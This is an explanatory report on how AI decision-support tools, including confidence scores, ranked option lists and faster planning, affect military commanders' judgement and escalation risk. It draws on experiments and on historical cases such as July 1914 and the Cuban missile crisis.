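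Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, divide analytic confidence into three parts:

- Reliability of available evidence is the extent to which a judgement rests on facts about the case and not on prior assumptions.
- Range of reasonable opinion is how widely informed people could differ about the probability.
- Responsiveness to new information is how much the estimate might change with further study in the time available.

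A 2007 briefing shows why a probability is not enough. CIA director Michael Hayden told President George W. Bush about a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Analysts were virtually certain that the site was military, but Hayden could find no plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel and no work on a weapon. He therefore said he had only low confidence that the site was part of a weapons programme. Bush replied that his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat, which was hard to claim with low confidence. In Hayden's account, Bush decided, "We will not strike the facility."

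Waiting also carried little risk. Analysts thought the reactor was years away from producing weapons-grade material, and the agencies could keep collecting evidence. Israel bombed the site later that year.

President Obama faced the reverse situation when the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the agency's bin Laden team put the chance at 95%, while the deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. In autumn 2010 Obama asked for more information. By spring 2011 the agencies had run out of ways to get it, and every week of delay gave the occupants another chance to leave. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the only major element of uncertainty that had changed was how much new information could change the estimates, and that this change was decisive. A screen that showed only probabilities would have made the Syrian reactor look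 like the stronger case for a strike, because the analysts were surer about it and agreed more.

These accounts come largely from the memoirs of Hayden and Morell, who had reputations to protect. Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore also ran an experiment with 223 officials at the US National War College in 2016. The officials read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. Each scenario included a probability and a short statement on each of the three parts of analytic confidence. The probability varied at random by 15 percentage points, and the statements also varied at random.

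How much analysts disagreed and how likely their estimates were to change both significantly affected the officials' support for action, while the effect of the evidence's reliability narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). On a seven-point scale, the officials' willingness to delay averaged 4.31 when analysts largely agreed and expected no change in their estimate. It was 5.19 when analysts agreed but thought more study could change the estimate, and 5.01 when they disagreed but expected no change.

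This is good evidence that officers understand the difference between a probability and its basis when someone points it out. It doesn't show that they would ask about the basis if a screen left it out. The captain most needs to know whether another minute of radar data is likely to change the 78%, and can't tell that from the score alone.

### Numbers instead of words

Officials have long resisted putting numbers on uncertain judgements. A common argument is that a precise figure such as "65%" makes a guess look rigorous, so decision-makers trust it too much and act too soon. Critics of AI confidence scores have much the same worry.

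*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this argument on 407 national security officials, most of them US military officers of about colonel's rank, and 3,017 online respondents. In the first experiment, people read about proposed operations, such as a raid to rescue hostages from the Islamic State. Half saw probabilities in words, such as "likely", and half saw numbers, such as "65 percent". Both groups then rated on seven-point scales how strongly they supported the operation and waiting for more information.

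If numbers caused haste, support for action should have risen and support for waiting should have fallen. Neither happened.

| Sample | Scenarios | Change in support for action when people saw numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,458 online respondents | All | −0.45 (p < 0.001) |
| 208 officials, National War College | All | −0.10 (p = 0.49) |
| The same 208 officials | Hostage raid with middling odds | −0.92 (p = 0.03) |
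| 199 officials, Air University | Hostage raid with middling odds | −0.81 (p < 0.001) |

Among the 199 officials at Air University, support for the raid fell from 5.33 to 4.52 and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Both changes are about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect.

The result is strong evidence against the claim that numbers cause haste, but weaker evidence that they make officers more cautious. The War College officials showed no significant change overall, and the two clear effects among them both came from the same hostage scenario. Their support for the drone strike hardly changed (−0.08).

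Participants given numbers may also have read about a worse operation than those given words. The researchers turned "unlikely" into 35% for the chance of harming civilians, but in an earlier survey of the literature that they cite, people typically took "unlikely" to mean about 16%. People took "very likely" to mean about 85%, while the researchers used 80% for the chance of rescuing the hostages if they were there. Participants who read the words saw a scale that placed each term between "remote" and "almost certainly", which should have reduced this difference but may not have removed it. Some of the added caution could therefore be a sensible response to worse odds.

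Numbers may also have led people to work out the raid's overall chance of success. In the middle version, the hostages had a 65% chance of being at the compound and, if they were there, an 80% chance of surviving. Multiplying these gives a 52% chance of success, which the words "likely" and "very likely" do not suggest. Friedman and colleagues leave open why numbers had this effect.

The captain's situation differs from the raid scenario in several ways. In the scenario, human analysts supplied the probabilities, and the text stressed that their judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. A machine's score rarely comes with such a reminder and may look like a measurement. The experiment also compared numerical probabilities with verbal ones, whereas the captain's alternative to "hostile, 78%" may be a plain "hostile", which conveys no doubt. If so, adding the score could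 make the captain more careful. Participants in the experiment also did not face the captain's four-minute limit.

Numbers had a worse effect on people who had to produce them. In a second experiment, participants judged 35 statements about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014. Officials who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose from seven verbal terms, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. The least accurate people accounted for most of this gap, and there was no significant difference among those who were more accurate than the median. If analysts enter their own probabilities into a system, the software may therefore combine exaggerated estimates into a single score.

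### High scores and low scores

The closest test of a machine's confidence score for each case is an Australian experiment reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024). In it, 131 students each completed 200 missions, choosing the better of two uncrewed vehicles in each. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Participants had up to 25 seconds to accept its recommendation or choose the other vehicle, and learned after each mission whether they had been right.

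About half of the students also saw the program's confidence rating, either "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They knew the ratings meant 90% and 60% confidence, and the program was right at those rates. On average, seeing the ratings made no difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust.

When the program displayed "somewhat confident", the students took longer, found the work harder and caught more of its mistakes, but also rejected more of its good advice. When it displayed "highly confident", they decided faster, agreed with it more and missed more of its mistakes. The two effects roughly cancelled out because both levels appeared equally often.

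Deciding faster on a high score is reasonable if the score is accurate. Of the "highly confident" recommendations, 10% were wrong, compared with 40% of the others, so the students had good reason to spend their effort on the doubtful cases. But a score can be high for a bad reason. Tatasciore and colleagues warn of cases in which the automation has missed information or has no access to it. The analyst's note on the Minab site would have been an example of such information.

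A military system may also lack the balance between high and low scores. If detection software discards everything below a threshold, commanders rarely see the low scores that made the students slow down. The display would then probably speed up decisions overall, although nobody seems to have tested this. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest studying what happens when one level is rare.

The experiment also varied how much of the program's reasoning people saw. More explanation helped them accept good advice and sped up correct decisions, but it neither helped them reject bad advice nor weakened the effect of a high confidence score.

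Earlier studies of displayed confidence have had mixed results. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots facing ice on their aircraft were less prone to automation bias when they could see the system's changing confidence. But the system's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so doing the opposite worked well. Bartlett and McCarley found no benefit from showing people a percentage or a likelihood ratio such as 39:1.

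The more recent results are just as mixed. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), on breast cancer care, found that high scores slightly raised trust and caused a small but significant drop in performance, probably because people relied on them too much. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing people the AI's confidence helped them follow the AI when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, where people and AI systems answered questions together, the AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to its answer.

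People also feel more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty is high. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and about 5.6 when it was low. The difference is small, and part of it could arise because cases that are easy for the AI are often easy for people too.

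That overlap also limits how much a low score can help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes a study by Zhang and others in which displaying the AI's confidence did not improve decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. A low score may rightly prompt the captain to look again, but if the software cannot interpret a smeared radar return, the captain may not be able to either.

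None of these experiments showed confidence scores to commanders deciding whether to use force. The West Point cadets in *What is Human in Judgment?* did not see a score for each aircraft.

### Learning to discount an overconfident machine

People can learn to correct for an overconfident machine if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 online participants a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's answer about which colour had more dots and its confidence score. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the score was the only useful clue. Participants judged whether the AI was right and were immediately told the answer. They did this 50 times, and the AI was right half the time.

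Li and Steyvers inflated the AI's confidence scores for one group, so that a score of about 75% meant the AI had an even chance of being right. In the first ten rounds, this group accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 48% in a group that saw scores without this inflation. Fifty rounds of feedback removed almost all of this difference, and by the last ten rounds the rates had fallen to 19% and 18%.

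Another group, whose AI was more often right when its confidence was low, found the pattern harder to learn, and 44% of them had still not learned it well by the end. People seem to expect a higher score to mean a better answer, and some continue to believe this despite the evidence.

Commanders rarely get feedback of this kind. They may never learn what a destroyed truck contained, and they learn even less about a target they decided not to strike. A captain facing a silent aircraft has no earlier rounds to learn from, so the 62% from the start of the experiment is a better guide to the captain's position than the 19% from the end. Neither figure is a forecast, because the captain can also see the aircraft's course and speed.

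A change in base rates can distort scores far more than Li and Steyvers did. They inflated every score by 1 on the log-odds scale, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. Moving a system from waters where half the tracks are hostile to waters where 1 in 100 is hostile inflates its scores by 4.6 on the same scale. Operators could in principle learn to correct for that too, but it would take them a long time, because 50 tracks in such waters would include, on average, only 0.5 hostile ones.

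### How overconfident are the officials themselves?

An overconfident AI system may still be better calibrated than the person reading its scores. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 probability judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials answered questions such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

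Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to every question. They did know something, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but they scored this badly because their estimates were too extreme.

The officials also tended to overestimate the chance of whatever the question proposed. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions of this kind the average total was 110%. A screen that labels a track "hostile" similarly presents the captain with one possibility, and the captain might find it more likely simply because it was named.

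These results weaken the assumption that a score distorts otherwise sound judgement. An officer who feels 95% sure may become more careful on seeing 78%. But the survey tested quick answers to general questions, not the identification of aircraft, and people who work together and have time to check may do better. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which were underconfident. So the 57% should not be compared directly with a machine's accuracy at 90%.

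Friedman also tested a brief training. Before the survey, a random subset of officials spent an average of two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better with less certainty. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who had not read it. Nearly all of the improvement came from more cautious answers. The officials took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Even with the training, they scored worse on average than someone who answered 50% every time.

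## Do ranked options narrow what a commander considers?

The captain's screen lists three ranked responses beside the 78%, with firing an interceptor at the top. A list like this can keep a commander from considering anything else, but so can a list from a human staff. In a 1994 experiment, airline pilots who received a computer's suggested route explored fewer alternatives in one case and more in another. Pilots who received no suggestion sometimes missed the best route.

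### How staffs already steer the choice

American commanders usually choose from options their staff has prepared. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes the operational planning team, a temporary group of officers from operations, intelligence, logistics and other fields. The team analyses the mission, develops courses of action, compares them and recommends one. Staffs often compare the courses of action in a table, with a row for each one and a weighted column for each criterion. They choose the rows, columns and weights, so they have already left out most of what the commander could do by the time the commander sees the table. A staff that wants a particular answer can also present its preferred plan alongside two weak ones.

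Staffs prepare some choices before an operation begins. E-International Relations (2022) describes "decision points", moments when planners expect the commander to face a key choice. Because the commander may have to choose quickly, planners usually list the possible responses in advance in a decision support matrix, essentially a spreadsheet that pairs events with prepared decisions. This helps when many reports arrive at once, but some scholars of command think it can make commanders inflexible. The article's main argument is that a decision is the output of a process, so software used early in the process shapes the result even if a person makes the final choice, though the same is true of a staff officer involved early.

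AI speeds up planning and increases the number of options. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, the experimental planner COA-GPT could cut planning from days or hours to seconds. In the DASH experiments, software produced about 300 solutions per problem. A staff can explain why it dropped one of four plans, but explaining why 290 of 300 ranked too low for the commander to read is much harder.

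AI can also hide the weights behind a ranking. In a spreadsheet, an officer can change a weight and see how the ranking changes. A language model that ranks three plans may have no explicit weights to change. If an officer asks for its reasons, it will write an explanation that may not match how it produced the ranking.

A machine's list may also look neutral, even though its designers chose the criteria for the ranking. A commander who knows that the operations officer always favours attack can discount that officer's advice, but software has no such reputation. This difference may matter little, because in the aircraft experiment at West Point, cadets switched their answers about equally often after advice from an AI and from a human analyst.

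### How the weights set the order

Suppose a commander has three options in a crisis, and someone has scored each from 0 to 10 on speed, military effect and escalation safety (how unlikely the option is to widen the conflict). The scores here are invented. The total for each option is:

total = (weight × speed) + (weight × military effect) + (weight × escalation safety)

| Option | Speed | Military effect | Escalation safety | Total with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
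|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 9 | 8 | 2 | 7.2 | 4.6 |
| Blockade | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Wait and verify | 2 | 3 | 9 | 3.8 | 6.4 |

The second set of weights reverses the order, although the options and their scores are the same. The ranking therefore depends on a judgement, more political than technical, about how much escalation matters. Weights that an engineer set months earlier for a war already under way may be badly wrong for a crisis that both sides still hope to end.

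A small change in the weights can change which option ranks first. If speed and military effect equally share the weight not given to escalation safety, the strike ranks first when escalation safety's weight is below about 0.43, the blockade ranks first from there up to 0.5, and waiting ranks first above 0.5. At a weight of 0.42, the strike scores 5.77 and the blockade 5.71. At 0.44, the blockade scores 5.72 and the strike 5.64. A list that shows only the order doesn't show whether the top option leads by 0.06 or by 1.6.

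Adding up scores also lets high scores on some criteria offset a disastrous score on another. With the first set of weights, the strike would still rank first, with 6.8, even if its escalation safety were 0. A staff could prevent this by excluding any option that scores below, say, 4 on escalation safety, and the blockade would then rank first. That cutoff is also a value judgement, but a commander could see and dispute it more easily.

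The choice of columns matters too. Waiting mainly helps by letting the commander learn more, and the table has no column for that. Suppose the staff adds one, scores the strike 1, the blockade 4 and waiting 9, and weights the four columns 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The strike still comes first, but its lead over waiting shrinks from 3.4 to 0.6.

### Anchoring, early stopping and omission

A ranked list can narrow a commander's thinking through anchoring, early stopping or omission. Anchoring means judging everything against the first answer, as the captain would by treating the interceptor as the plan and asking only whether anything is wrong with it. In early stopping, the captain reads the top line, finds it acceptable and never gets to "turn away and keep watching". Omission means the list leaves out an option, such as asking a nearby airliner to try to reach the silent pilot. Shuffling the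 list might reduce anchoring and early stopping, but it could not add a missing option.

People may anchor on a machine's answer even when they distrust it. In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman had participants check a simulated program's plans for sending out delivery trucks, a stand-in for military route planning. The program's accuracy ranged from 100% to 40%. Participants trusted the less accurate versions less, but they still checked the plans less well whenever the program was imperfect. Those who reported more experience with route planning and AI did worse. Frame and colleagues suggest that participants may have anchored on the program's wrong answer. But a plan with no mistakes may also be easier to check, so the drop in performance doesn't show that people would have done better without the program.

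In a thesis on AI support for high-stakes decisions, Zhang found that people were especially likely to over-rely on recommendations when a decision was hard and after they had used the AI repeatedly. Showing them which features the AI had relied on, a common form of explanation, did not fix this. The participants were lay people doing simple tasks, but hard decisions and repeated use are both normal in a headquarters.

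### From a full list to a single recommendation

Engineers use levels of automation to describe how much a machine narrows a person's choices. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale in 1978. At level 1 the person works without help. At level 2 the computer offers a complete set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before acting. At level 10 it acts without any input from the person.

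The captain's screen falls between levels 3 and 4 because it shows a few options but also marks a favourite. Nobody can read a complete list of thousands of possible plans, so level 2 is impractical for such problems, even though it may seem the safest choice. Any usable system has to leave most plans out, as a staff does. It therefore matters which plans the system omits and whether the commander can get them back.

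The US Navy had to make this choice for an upgrade to its Tomahawk cruise missile. Earlier versions were "fire-and-forget", but the new one would let commanders redirect missiles in flight. *The tactical Tomahawk conundrum* explains that this required a system of human control where none had existed, so designers had no experienced users to study. Cummings and Guerlain instead used a decision ladder, a diagram of the steps a person takes to process information and what the person knows after each one. It helped them identify which steps in supervising the missiles a computer could take over and, equally important in their view, where automation should not be used. Their approach assigns automation step by step, so a computer might work out which missiles can reach a new target and leave the choice among them to a person.

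### Thirty pilots and four storms

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested how the amount of computer help changes the search for alternatives. Thirty airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, had to reroute simulated flights around bad weather. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three designs:

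- **Drawing:** pilots drew their own routes, and the computer worked out details such as fuel and arrival time.
- **On request:** pilots could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic:** the computer also suggested a route as soon as the case began.

The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group took the computer's route or one like it. For the flight from Oakland, the figure is the number who passed the storm on the same side as the computer's route.

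| Flight from | Quality of the computer's route | Drawing | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland | Reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland | Best for fuel and time | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Cheyenne | Poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Albuquerque | Reasonable | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The Portland flight gives the clearest evidence of early stopping. Six of the ten pilots who drew their own routes worked out more than one route in detail, compared with one in ten in each of the other groups. They had to choose each leg on an enlarged map, which showed that the shortest path ran close to the forecast storm. That led them to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong, and six of them chose a wider detour. Most pilots in the other groups looked at the computer's route on a national map and decided it was fine. That route was reasonable, so stopping early did no harm in this case.

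The Cheyenne flight tested how pilots respond to a bad suggestion. The computer treated the forecast as certain and automatically suggested an eastern route between two severe storms. Four of the ten pilots who were given this suggestion took it, but not blindly. Nine of the ten worked out routes in more than one general direction, more than in either of the other groups. Several drew up a western route, saw that it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then chose the eastern route without examining it as closely. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

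These pilots treated the suggestion as a default. For the captain, this means looking at alternatives is not enough. A captain could carefully consider turning away, find one fault with it and return to the interceptor, even though it has faults too.

Layton and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that a system's design induced 40% of its users, four of the ten pilots, to choose a poor plan. One of the ten pilots who drew their own routes chose the same poor route without any suggestion, so the design accounts for at most three of the four. With only ten pilots in each group, a difference between four and one could easily be due to chance. The Portland result, nine against two, is much stronger evidence.

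On the Oakland flight, pilots did better with the computer's suggestion. All ten who received one went north of the storm. Four of the ten who drew their own routes went south, which took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in the drawing group had not looked at the wind map, so they did not know that a southern route faced a strong headwind. On the Cheyenne flight, one of the pilots without suggestions flew east around the entire storm and used 24% more fuel than a more reasonable western route would have.

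On the Albuquerque flight, experienced pilots disagreed about how to weigh safety against time and fuel. The northern route saved 3 minutes and about 2% of the fuel, but the storm was drifting towards it. Ten of the 30 pilots chose the southern route, accepting the extra time and fuel for more safety. Layton and colleagues say there is no objective way to decide who was right. A program that ranked the routes by fuel and time would have put the northern route first for all 30 pilots.

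The pilots faced no enemy, and their computer suggested a single route each time rather than a ranked list. It was also primitive by today's standards. But the Cheyenne error came from treating an uncertain forecast as fact, and a modern planner could do the same with an intelligence estimate.

### Options that never appear

All the pilots could draw their own routes, including those who were unhappy with the computer's suggestions. A commander may not have that freedom. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) argues that the worst narrowing happens before the commander starts to choose. Talbert is a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command. His "triage trap" is a workflow in which AI determines which options reach the commander.

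Talbert distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias. In automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the system recommended it. In the triage trap, the system shows a single "best" target after filtering out the others, so the commander can only approve or refuse. Teaching officers to be sceptical may help with a bad recommendation, but they can't easily question the removal of targets they never saw. He therefore wants doctrine to specify when a system must show competing explanations, other targets or its own uncertainty, even if that takes longer.

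He also distinguishes the trap from a rule about who may decide. Military doctrine on delegation assumes that commanders can see their options. An officer could have full authority over a strike and still have no real choice if the software offered only one target.

His best example comes from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. An AI system was watching a hotel's surveillance cameras for members of the opposing team. One of them left by a side exit in a simple disguise, with his head lowered. The system did not recognise him, so it ranked that camera's feed below more confident matches from elsewhere. Another sensor later suggested that he had left, and an analyst rewound the footage and recognised him by his uneven walk.

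The footage had not been deleted, but its low ranking had the same effect as omission until someone had a reason to look. The triage trap and automation bias are therefore less distinct than Talbert suggests. A commander with four minutes to decide will never see a plan ranked 250th, even though it is on the list.

There is little evidence that ranked options narrow what commanders consider in real operations. One exercise shows that such narrowing is possible, but not that it is common. Talbert cites reporting on Israel's Lavender system, but the Israeli military disputes that reporting, and Talbert says that alternatives there may have been missing or only nominally present. He classes the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as a different kind of failure, because the crews could see the contradicting evidence and gave it too little weight.

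People also leave things out without AI, as when the analyst's note about the Minab site never reached the record that planners used. A staff's table of three plans can omit a fourth just as a software ranking can. But a commander can ask officers what they left out, and they may remember, whereas options discarded by software can be recovered only if its designers made it keep them.

An enemy can also exploit a filter. Talbert cites reports of large Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert, where decoy artillery and misleading movements drew strikes away from real forces. The side that fired at the decoys reportedly lost about half its force, though details are limited. An opponent who learns what a system ranks highly can supply more of it. In a crisis, a third party that wanted a war could do this to make an attack look imminent.

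### Staff colleges try AI-generated plans

Most of the newest military trials take place in staff colleges, where mid-career officers learn to plan. These trials suggest that language models can help a team consider a wider range of ideas, but the trials measure this poorly.

A small number of students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College had access to a language model during four of the five planning exercises in 2024–25. Chapa and Cantu, a faculty member and a graduate, studied its use with surveys and records of how often students consulted it. The students used it most in mission analysis, an early step in which a team tries to gather as many ideas as possible, and less when developing and comparing courses of action.

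Students also turned to the model more when working outside their own field. An Army artillery officer was much keener to use it when the exercise made him a logistics or information planner. Students working in their own fields often found its answers redundant, and small teams tended to ask one another instead. The students seem to have used the model more to fill gaps in their knowledge than to make decisions for them. But they were free to ignore it, and we can't tell from records of use whether their plans became more varied.

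Chapa and Cantu recommend requiring teams to use AI outputs at set points, including when they compare courses of action. This could reveal a neglected option, but it could also anchor officers to the AI's output just as they are choosing, unless they write down their own views before seeing it.

The US Army's staff college has tested AI in wargaming, the step in which planners play out each course of action against an enemy's likely responses. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026) explains that wargaming exposes a plan's weaknesses, but that static maps and manual judgements of outcomes limit the traditional method. Defense.info's *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (2026) cites that article as evidence that AI significantly expanded the number of options planners explored, where a traditional exercise examined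 a few in depth. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) presents another trial at the college as a model for the wider Army and claims gains in speed, depth and rigour. These reports are encouraging, but they come from people who want the Army to adopt the technology, so they need independent testing.

A longer list of options does not necessarily contain more kinds of option. Layton and colleagues counted the routes a pilot tried separately from the general directions, such as north or south of the storm. A planning tool that lists 40 ways to strike but does not include waiting offers only one kind of option. By Stanley's description, every course of action Maven generates is an attack.

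The size of the staff also affects which options come up. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a test at the Army college that compared a staff of 14 students with a team of two who used AI agents built on a Palantir platform. If a headquarters permanently replaced the larger staff with the smaller team, it would have 12 fewer people to suggest something the software had missed. The remaining two might produce more plans than the 14 but overlook a fact that only one of the missing officers knew, such as a port closure.

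The order in which a program finds its options can narrow the choice too. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) concludes that software can support decisions during a ground battle, and that in some scenarios it can finish a full analysis in time. In others, showing results one by one as the program searches for improvements may be better. A commander who has to act early would then choose from the options found so far. The paper does not settle how best to group the results so that the decision-maker can understand them.

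### When a shorter list helps

Removing options can improve decisions. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 online participants each played ten rounds of a game in which a wildfire spreads across a grid of 100 squares. At each step, the player chose one burning square to put out. An AI scored every burning square, and the system let the player choose only from the highest-scoring ones.

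The researchers varied how strict the filter was. They rescaled the AI's scores so that the worst square had 0 and the best had 1, then allowed every square whose score was within a set distance of the best. They also added a small random boost to the other squares' scores. A distance of 1 let players choose any burning square, while a distance of 0 left them almost nothing except the AI's top-scoring square. Players did best at a distance of about 0.1. They did about 30% better than players without the filter, measured by how much of the forest caught fire, and about 2% better than the AI playing alone.

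This is strong evidence that narrowing a choice does not always make it worse. The filter prevented bad moves, and people still contributed by choosing among moves that the AI rated almost equally. The filter also did not require players to know when to trust the AI, which people in other experiments found difficult.

Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a toy game and that high-stakes uses would need attention to safety. The AI was also much better than people at this game, and everyone agreed on the aim. Nobody has shown that an AI is better than experienced officers at managing a crisis, where even allies may disagree about what counts as success. The researchers also tested each setting of the filter on 400 games, but a navy cannot repeat a real confrontation to find out how many options its captain should see.

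The same filter would be dangerous if the weights behind the scores were wrong. Applied at a distance of 0.1 to the choice between strike, blockade and waiting, it would select options according to the weights, whatever the actual situation. The first set of weights gives rescaled scores of 1 for the strike, 0.53 for the blockade and 0 for waiting, so the commander would see only the strike. The second set gives 1 for waiting, 0.67 for the blockade and 0 for the strike, so the commander would see only the advice to wait.

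## Do shorter deliberations make escalation more likely?

Shorter deliberation can make escalation more likely, but how leaders use their time seems to matter more than how much they have. In October 1962, several days of discussion moved President Kennedy and his advisers from an air strike on Cuba to a naval blockade. In July 1914, Austria-Hungary's leaders discussed Serbia for weeks and chose war. A study of 31 more recent foreign policy decisions found that time limits made very little difference to the outcome. That finding offers little reassurance about cases where leaders have only minutes, such as a computer warning of a nuclear attack.

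### The argument and the reply

A leader in a hurry will probably weigh fewer options and check a warning against less evidence. Each side also has less time to show restraint or to notice it in the other. If the captain in the strait broadcasts a warning, a lost pilot needs a minute or two to hear it and turn away, and a captain who fires before then won't find out that the pilot would have turned.

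Afzal (2026), in *AI Is Raising Nuclear Risks in South Asia*, argues that hesitation has often restrained India and Pakistan, and that AI leaves less room for hesitation. Afzal's example is their crisis of May 2025, when rapid detection of activity near the border reportedly set off faster alerts and shortened the time between seeing a move and responding. The evidence is thin because the article doesn't identify the incident or show that AI caused the faster alerts, and because the two governments contained the crisis.

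Haste can also make sensible precautions dangerous. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by Dennis Phua, points out that leaders need less confidence to respond to an event than to interpret it. China's exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, for example, could have been political signalling, coercion or preparation for war. AI can flag the ships in seconds, but it can't determine what their commanders intend. A government that isn't sure may send more surveillance aircraft just in case. The other side may read those aircraft as preparation for an attack and respond, so that each government is soon reacting partly to the effects of its own caution.

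Johnson goes further, arguing that AI decision-support tools will be fundamentally destabilising in strategic decisions because they replace human critical thinking, empathy and intuition. This argument depends on leaders otherwise using their time for empathy and critical thinking, which they do sometimes but not always.

Delay can also escalate a crisis. While one side deliberates, the other may move its forces forward or take silence for weakness. Slow communication was a danger in the Cuban missile crisis, when American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode a long letter in which Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed a settlement. The two governments set up a direct hotline the following year. Quick and accurate warning can also prevent a mistaken response, for example by showing that an approaching bomber has turned back. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*,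 writers on new technology and inadvertent escalation often discount this calming effect of better information.

Neither side can be right in general, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 unidentified aircraft approach warships, one at a time, and the captains can fire at once or wait another minute. Waiting lets them clear 80% of the harmless aircraft, but 20% of the attackers launch a missile during that minute.

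| Attackers among the 1,000 aircraft | Harmless aircraft spared by waiting | Missile attacks suffered by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 720 | 20 |
| 500 | 400 | 100 |
| 900 | 80 | 180 |

Either kind of mistake could start a war. Waiting the extra minute looks very valuable in the first row and reckless in the last, so its value depends on how likely an attack was to begin with. It also depends on whether any new evidence arrives in that minute.

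### July 1914

The outbreak of the First World War is the usual example of leaders running out of time. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia for the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914. It gave Serbia a 48-hour ultimatum on 23 July and declared war on 28 July. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Germany gave Russia 12 hours to reverse the order and declared war on 1 August. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could finish mobilising, so its generals saw each day of diplomacy as a day lost. Britain had proposed a conference, and the Kaiser had suggested that Austria-Hungary halt after taking Belgrade, but neither proposal prevented war.

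This fits the critics' argument well if the story starts on 23 July, but much less well if it starts on 28 June, because the decision that led to all the others was slow. Germany promised its support in early July, and Austria-Hungary's ministers then argued for about two weeks over what to demand. The Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, opposed war at first, but further deliberation led him to support it by the middle of the month.

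Some historians also think that a quick attack on Serbia in early July, while Europe was still shocked by the murder, might have remained a local war. Nobody can test this, but if it is right, the delay made a wider war more likely. Governments chose the deadlines of 48 and 12 hours. No technology required them, just as none requires a headquarters to finish every strike within 25 minutes.

### Cuba in October 1962

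Kennedy learned on the morning of 16 October that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. That day he and most of his advisers leaned towards bombing them. By 20 October he had settled on a blockade, which stopped further weapons from arriving and gave Khrushchev time to back down. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles on 28 October.

The Cuban missile crisis is the best historical evidence that a few more days can prevent a disaster. If Kennedy had needed to decide on the first day, he would probably have chosen an air strike. American planners expected that an air strike might lead to an invasion. They didn't know that the Soviet Union had about 40,000 troops in Cuba, several times their estimate, and battlefield nuclear weapons.

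The days were useful partly because the advisers learned new facts, such as that the Air Force could not promise to destroy every missile by bombing. Four days of repeating their first opinions would have helped much less. The delay also carried risks. Soviet crews worked on the missile sites throughout, and on 27 October, after the blockade had begun, a Soviet unit shot down an American plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy chose not to retaliate, but the longer the two forces faced each other, the more chances there were for such an incident.

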